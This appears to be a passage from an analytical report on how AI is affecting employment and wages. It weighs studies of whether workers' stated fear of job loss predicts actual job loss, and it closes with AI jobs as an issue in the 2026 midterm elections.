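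Goldman Sachs expects larger effects later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported the bank's forecast that AI could push about 9% of workers out of their current jobs. The bank found that in the past, each 1% rise in productivity due to technology led to job losses for up to about 0.6% of workers. It assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%, which at that rate gives 9%. Many of those workers would find other jobs, and past effects on unemployment faded within about two years.

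The forecast depends on the 15% figure and on AI having the same effect as earlier technologies. Goldman Sachs also found that companies tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns. If they do so again, a healthy job market in 2026 is weak evidence that jobs are safe, especially since only a quarter of US workplaces use AI so far.

The bank's historical evidence and the ADP data differ on how employment falls. The bank examined 25 occupations that technology had hit hard, such as photo processors, typists and travel agents. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% in five years. The rate at which people left or lost their jobs rose in 19 of the 25, by an average of 3.8 points, while the hiring rate fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. In the ADP data, employment falls mostly through reduced hiring. This may be because AI is at an earlier stage, when companies are unsure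 how much work it can do and find it easier to leave a vacancy open than to dismiss someone.

Other researchers think the effect is on pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, drawing on Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Edlich and Slok found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in the most exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023. They put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Slok had asked in June, "where is the AI jobs crisis?" Both authors work for the investment firm Apollo.

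Their use of actual AI activity avoids guesses about what AI could do, but the pattern of losses is odd. AI use is generally highest in well-paid office work, yet the decline was 24.3% among service workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. Low-paid workers' wages rose quickly after the pandemic, and a later slowdown in that growth could look like an effect of AI. The method accounts for lasting differences between occupations and for changes that affect all of them in a given year, but not for a slowdown limited to low-paid jobs. Neither the ADP data nor the Danish records show a similar loss of pay.

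### Which workers are affected

Researchers agree that AI had not caused mass unemployment by the time of the June poll. Where they find harm, it is most often among people in their early twenties trying to enter occupations exposed to AI. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and Britain, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. Researchers disagree mainly about the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI may be playing a meaningful role, while Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in Denmark but could not link it to firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite a 2026 paper, *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

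Goldman Sachs sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. The occupations are similar in Denmark, where early-career employment fell in software development, customer support, marketing and the legal professions.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that beginners are vulnerable because much of what they know comes from textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well. Experienced workers also rely on what they have learned through practice and from colleagues. In the ADP data, employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend heavily on knowledge from written sources, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained on the job. If this explanation is right, companies could later run short of experienced staff because they are hiring fewer beginners now.

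*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims, which are better suited to finding people who have lost a job than people who could not get one. Like layoff counts, claims mostly miss graduates who never get a first job, because these graduates usually cannot claim.

Older workers may be less likely to lose their jobs to AI but suffer more if they do. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that among people displaced from AI-exposed jobs, those aged 35 or over have suffered most, and that finding new work takes about five weeks longer.

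Concern in the June poll was fairly even across age groups, although the measured harm to employment varies by age. Some of the concern among older people may be for adult children living at home who cannot find entry-level work.

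## What fear of job loss predicts, and what changes it

Economists have often tested whether workers can tell when their job is at risk. They ask workers for the percentage chance of losing their job, then interview the same people later to find out whether they lost it. These studies cover job loss from any cause, and most of the data predate ChatGPT, but they give a rough idea of how well a worker's fear predicts job loss.

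### Do people who expect to lose their job lose it?

*Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior* (Stephens, 2003), an early American study, found that workers who rated their chance of losing their job higher were more likely to lose it, even after accounting for demographic traits associated with job loss. The study used answers from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over 50 and their spouses.

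Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used 26,640 answers from the same survey, collected between 1992 and 2013. Among workers who put their chance of losing their job at zero, 1.9% lost it within 12 months. Among workers with similar jobs, pay and time with their employer, actual job loss was about 0.8 percentage points higher for each extra 10 points of stated chance. At that rate, about 6% of workers who said 50% would lose their job, which is three times the rate for those who said zero but far below 50%.

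Other studies also find that workers who report a higher chance of losing their jobs are generally more likely to lose them, but that workers overestimate the chance. Dickerson and Green (2009), in *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity*, followed workers in Germany and Australia. Mueller and Spinnewijn (2022), in *Expectations Data, Labor Market and Job Search*, used the New York Fed's monthly Survey of Consumer Expectations.

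| Study | Workers | Period ahead | Average stated chance (%) | Share who lost a job (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendren | US, mostly over 50, 1992–2013 | 12 months | 15.7 | 3.1 |
| Mueller and Spinnewijn | US, aged 20–65, 2013–2020 | 12 months | 14.8 | 10.3 |
| Dickerson and Green | Germany, 1999–2005 | 2 years | 21.4 | 9.7 |
| Dickerson and Green | Australia, 2001–2007 | 12 months | 10.1 | 4.9 |

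Workers in the two American studies gave similar chances of losing their jobs, but the studies found very different rates of actual job loss, mainly because they counted different things. Hendren counted only people who lost a job involuntarily. Mueller and Spinnewijn counted moves from work into unemployment, which include some people who quit and leave out those who went straight to another job. They also had to estimate the 12-month figure from a three-month rate of 2.7%, because the New York Fed interviews each person for no more than a year. American workers clearly overestimate the risk, but it is hard to say whether their estimates are five times the actual rate or less than one and a half times it.

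Part of the overestimate comes from the way people answer. Someone whose true chance is 1% can overestimate it by a lot but underestimate it by at most one percentage point, and some people say 50% when they mean they have no idea. Dickerson and Green checked two other explanations: workers might quit before their employer can dismiss them, or they might be right about the danger but wrong about the date. Neither explained much of the overestimate.

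Workers have continued to overestimate their risk of job loss. Balleer, Duernecker and Forstner (2026) found that German workers overestimated their two-year risk of leaving a job by about 6 percentage points, or 45%. *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021) found that most Australian workers overestimated their risk year after year, while a smaller group kept underestimating it. The average overestimate grew in downturns.

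Workers are too optimistic, however, about finding another job if they lose theirs. Among Germans who had said it would be easy to find another job as good as their own and then lost theirs, fewer than half had one the following year. In the New York Fed's data, workers thought they had a 55% chance of finding a job within three months if they lost theirs, but only 40% of unemployed people found one in that time.

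These two mistakes partly cancel out. By their own estimates, workers had a 6.6% chance of losing their job and still being out of work three months later (0.148 × 0.447). The actual rates give 6.1% (0.103 × 0.597). The 6.1% is probably too high, because the unemployed include long-term job seekers, who find work more slowly than people who have just lost a job. Still, a worker who overestimates the chance of losing a job does not necessarily overestimate the danger to the family's income.

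### The New York Fed's recent readings

In December 2025, the average American worker estimated a 15.2% chance of losing their job within a year, up from 13.8% in November, Ryser reports in *Job Worries Mount, Short-Term Inflation Views Rise*. The expected chance of finding a new job after losing one fell to 43.1%, the lowest since the survey began. The New York Fed's *Labor Market Expectations Deteriorate as Job Finding Expectations Reach Series Low* (2026) reports that this was the second record low in six months. In a later 2026 reading, the two figures were 15.1% and 43.7%, according to FOX 5 New York's *As prices increase, Americans more pessimistic about finances, new survey shows*.

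A 15% chance of job loss is only slightly higher than usual. The typical monthly reading between June 2013 and December 2025 was 13.4%, with a low of 10.8% in February 2022 and a high of 20.9% in April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, according to CEIC's *United States Survey of Consumer Expectations*. Workers' pessimism about finding another job was much more unusual.

This small rise is compatible with Quinnipiac's nine-point increase in the share of workers worried that AI might make their job obsolete. If nine in every 100 workers became worried and each raised their stated chance of job loss by 10 points, the average would rise by only 0.9 points. Many workers may also expect AI to threaten their job in five years, but the New York Fed's question covers only the next 12 months.

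Average fear of job loss can also stay steady while the actual risk changes. Du, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles*, compared workers' expectations with a computer model's forecasts, which used the economic data available at the time. Workers' expectations moved in the right direction but too slowly. Workers with less education were the slowest to adjust, although recessions hit them hardest.

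### Why nobody can check the 53% in this way

Mueller and Spinnewijn argue that to measure whether a group is too fearful, researchers need expectations and outcomes for the same risk, period and people. The household question in the June poll meets none of these conditions. Ipsos asked about concern, which has no correct value, and included household members it did not interview. It also set no time limit, so a worried respondent whose household has lost no jobs by June 2027 could fairly say the worry was about a later year.

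German and Australian workers overestimated their risk by a factor of two, but that is also no reason to halve the 53%, which is a share of people rather than an estimated probability. People can be concerned about a small chance without misjudging it.

Ipsos could still test whether concern predicts job loss, because its respondents belong to a standing panel. It could ask them in a year whether anyone at home had lost a job, and compare the "very concerned" with the "not at all concerned". Answers in words can predict job loss. Before 1999, the German survey asked workers whether they would lose their job within two years, with four possible answers from "definitely" to "definitely not". Of those who answered "definitely", 42% lost their job in that time, compared with 6.4% of those who answered "definitely not". Dickerson and Green looked at 6,696 people who answered in words in 1998 and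 on a scale from 0 to 100 in 1999, and found that the numerical answers predicted job loss more accurately.

The poll has too few respondents to test whether fear of losing a job to AI predicts losing one. Around 2,700 of them probably had jobs. At the 2026 rate of about 12,900 job cuts attributed to AI each month, only two or three of them would lose a job that way in a year.

### What people do when they are afraid

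Fear of job loss can change how a household behaves even when the worker keeps the job. Hendren found that when workers put their chance of losing their job above 50%, their spouses were about 2 percentage points more likely to have started working than the spouses of workers who put it at zero. That is a large increase, because normally only 3.9% of spouses started work between one survey and the next. The effect was just as strong among couples in which the worried partner kept the job. This is a good reason to ask about the household, as Ipsos did.

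Worried workers also buy cheaper cars and are less likely to buy new ones, according to Pettinicchi and Vellekoop's *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances* (2019). In a separate American survey, Hendren found that families spent 2.7% less on food one to two years before a breadwinner became unemployed, while that person was still working.

The Australian study found only limited signs that worried workers who kept their jobs cut their spending. Stephens found little evidence that people who expected to lose their jobs had to cut spending less afterward than people whose job loss was unexpected. Perhaps many who expected it could not save enough in time. The June poll does not show whether the concerned 53% had changed anything in their lives.

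### Telling people about AI

Survey experiments can show what causes worry, because researchers randomly assign the information each person receives. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang on how forecasts about AI affect fear of job loss. In March 2024, they surveyed 2,440 American adults. According to ScienceBlog, three groups read forecasts that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and a control group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on several policies.

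Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, although Menon and Zhang had expected the forecasts with the shortest timelines to have the most effect. They suggest that people found the 2060 forecast more credible than a claim that human-level AI was two years away. The result could also be due to chance. If none of the three forecasts had a real effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability that at least one would look significant at the 5% level would be about 14% (1 − 0.95³).

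The forecasts hardly changed support for policies such as retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation, although people who read them expected automation somewhat sooner. Small effects could have gone undetected. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the share who were worried would have had to differ by 5 or 6 percentage points between two groups to be distinguishable from chance.

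The headline of UC Merced's own news story, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, is misleading. Menon and Zhang tested whether a forecast adds to people's worry. Polls show that many people were already worried, and they may have learned nothing new from a paragraph about 2026.

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Using generative AI did not make participants see their own jobs as more at risk either, and it gave them a more positive view of the technology. Yet it also made them more supportive of progressive social policy. This suggests that fear for their own jobs is not the only reason people want a stronger safety net. Participants may have been thinking of other workers.

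*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) summarizes earlier trials that gave workers information about how easily machines could do their jobs. Golin and Rauh (2022) found that this information increased support for redistribution but had little effect on plans to retrain. Lergetporer and colleagues (2023) found that workers underestimated how much of their occupation machines could do, and changed their training plans when they learned the truth. The difference in the retraining results may come from what workers already knew, since information can only change their plans if it surprises them.

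In these trials, support for government help sometimes rose without any rise in personal fear, and sometimes did not rise at all. The 53% is therefore not reliable evidence that a majority wants retraining programs, benefits or regulation.

### Did the layoffs cause the fear?

Reuters reported the June result alongside a wave of AI-related job cuts, which suggests that the cuts had frightened people. None of these experiments tested that directly, because a forecast about human-level AI is a weaker signal than news that Block has laid off 4,000 people.

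The closest evidence comes from older layoffs. People answer the New York Fed's survey on different days, so Raposo (2025), in *Essays on Information in Frictional Labor Markets*, could compare answers from just before and just after layoff announcements. The study used the largest American layoffs that made the news between 2014 and 2019. On average, workers' stated chance of losing their own job did not change.

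After the layoffs that Americans searched for most on Google, however, the average stated chance rose by 3.5 points and stayed higher for about two weeks. By the third week, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Raposo calls the findings correlational, partly because beliefs had sometimes begun to shift before the news came out.

If AI layoffs work the same way, they are unlikely to explain much of the 53%. On May 20, Intuit announced its cuts and Meta carried out its own. Ipsos interviewed people 14 to 19 days later, by which time the effect of an earlier famous layoff would have been fading. The big announcements from October 2025 onward also came at least 27 days apart, long enough for each scare to pass before the next.

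AI layoffs may worry people for longer, though. An accountant learns almost nothing about their own future when a retailer closes its stores, but a claim like Block's gives them a reason to worry that will still apply three weeks later.

The New York Fed's monthly readings are evidence against a simple link between AI layoffs and fear of job loss. More than half of the job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 came in October. In November, the average chance workers gave of losing their job fell slightly, to its lowest level since December 2024. It rose in December, when employers attributed almost no cuts to AI. The readings cover every cause of job loss, so other changes could hide a small rise in fear of AI, but a large one should have been visible.

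Layoffs close to home probably matter more than layoffs in the news. *U.S. Workers Expecting Layoffs* (Heimlich, 2006) reported that 13% of American workers in 2006 thought they were likely to lose their job in the coming year, compared with 25% of those who had seen co-workers laid off in the previous six months. Spreading fear explains at most part of that gap, because a company that has just cut staff may well do so again.

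News of layoffs may change people's view of the economy more than their view of their own job. In Raposo's data, workers in the state where a layoff took place were no more worried about their own job than workers elsewhere. But the day after the announcement, they put the chance of a rise in national unemployment 12 points higher. Something similar could have happened in 2026, when people were much more likely to be concerned about jobs in some professions than about a job in their own household.

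A single poll taken after the layoffs, with no earlier result for comparison, cannot show that fear of job loss rose. Even if it did rise, the cause could have been something else, such as better AI tools or warnings from politicians. Comparing respondents who had heard about the layoffs with those who had not would not identify the cause either, because people who are already worried pay more attention to such news. Ipsos could have learned more by showing a random half of the sample a short report on Intuit's cuts before asking the household question. That would have measured the immediate effect of reading about one layoff, but not the effect of eight months of headlines.

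### AI jobs in the midterm elections

Job losses from AI became a campaign issue in the November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers.

The publication Transformer doubted that AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). But it found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly and groups favoring AI safety had done well.

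The results provide little evidence about fear of job loss in particular, because candidates raised it together with electricity prices, which worried more people in the June poll, and a voter who was afraid for a job could find candidates in either party who shared the concern. Voters who fear for their own jobs also may not be the ones most troubled by AI's effect on the country. In the survey for *What is Work For?*, people who saw work mainly as a transaction were the most anxious about AI's effect on society, while those who worked for status or community were more worried about their own jobs.
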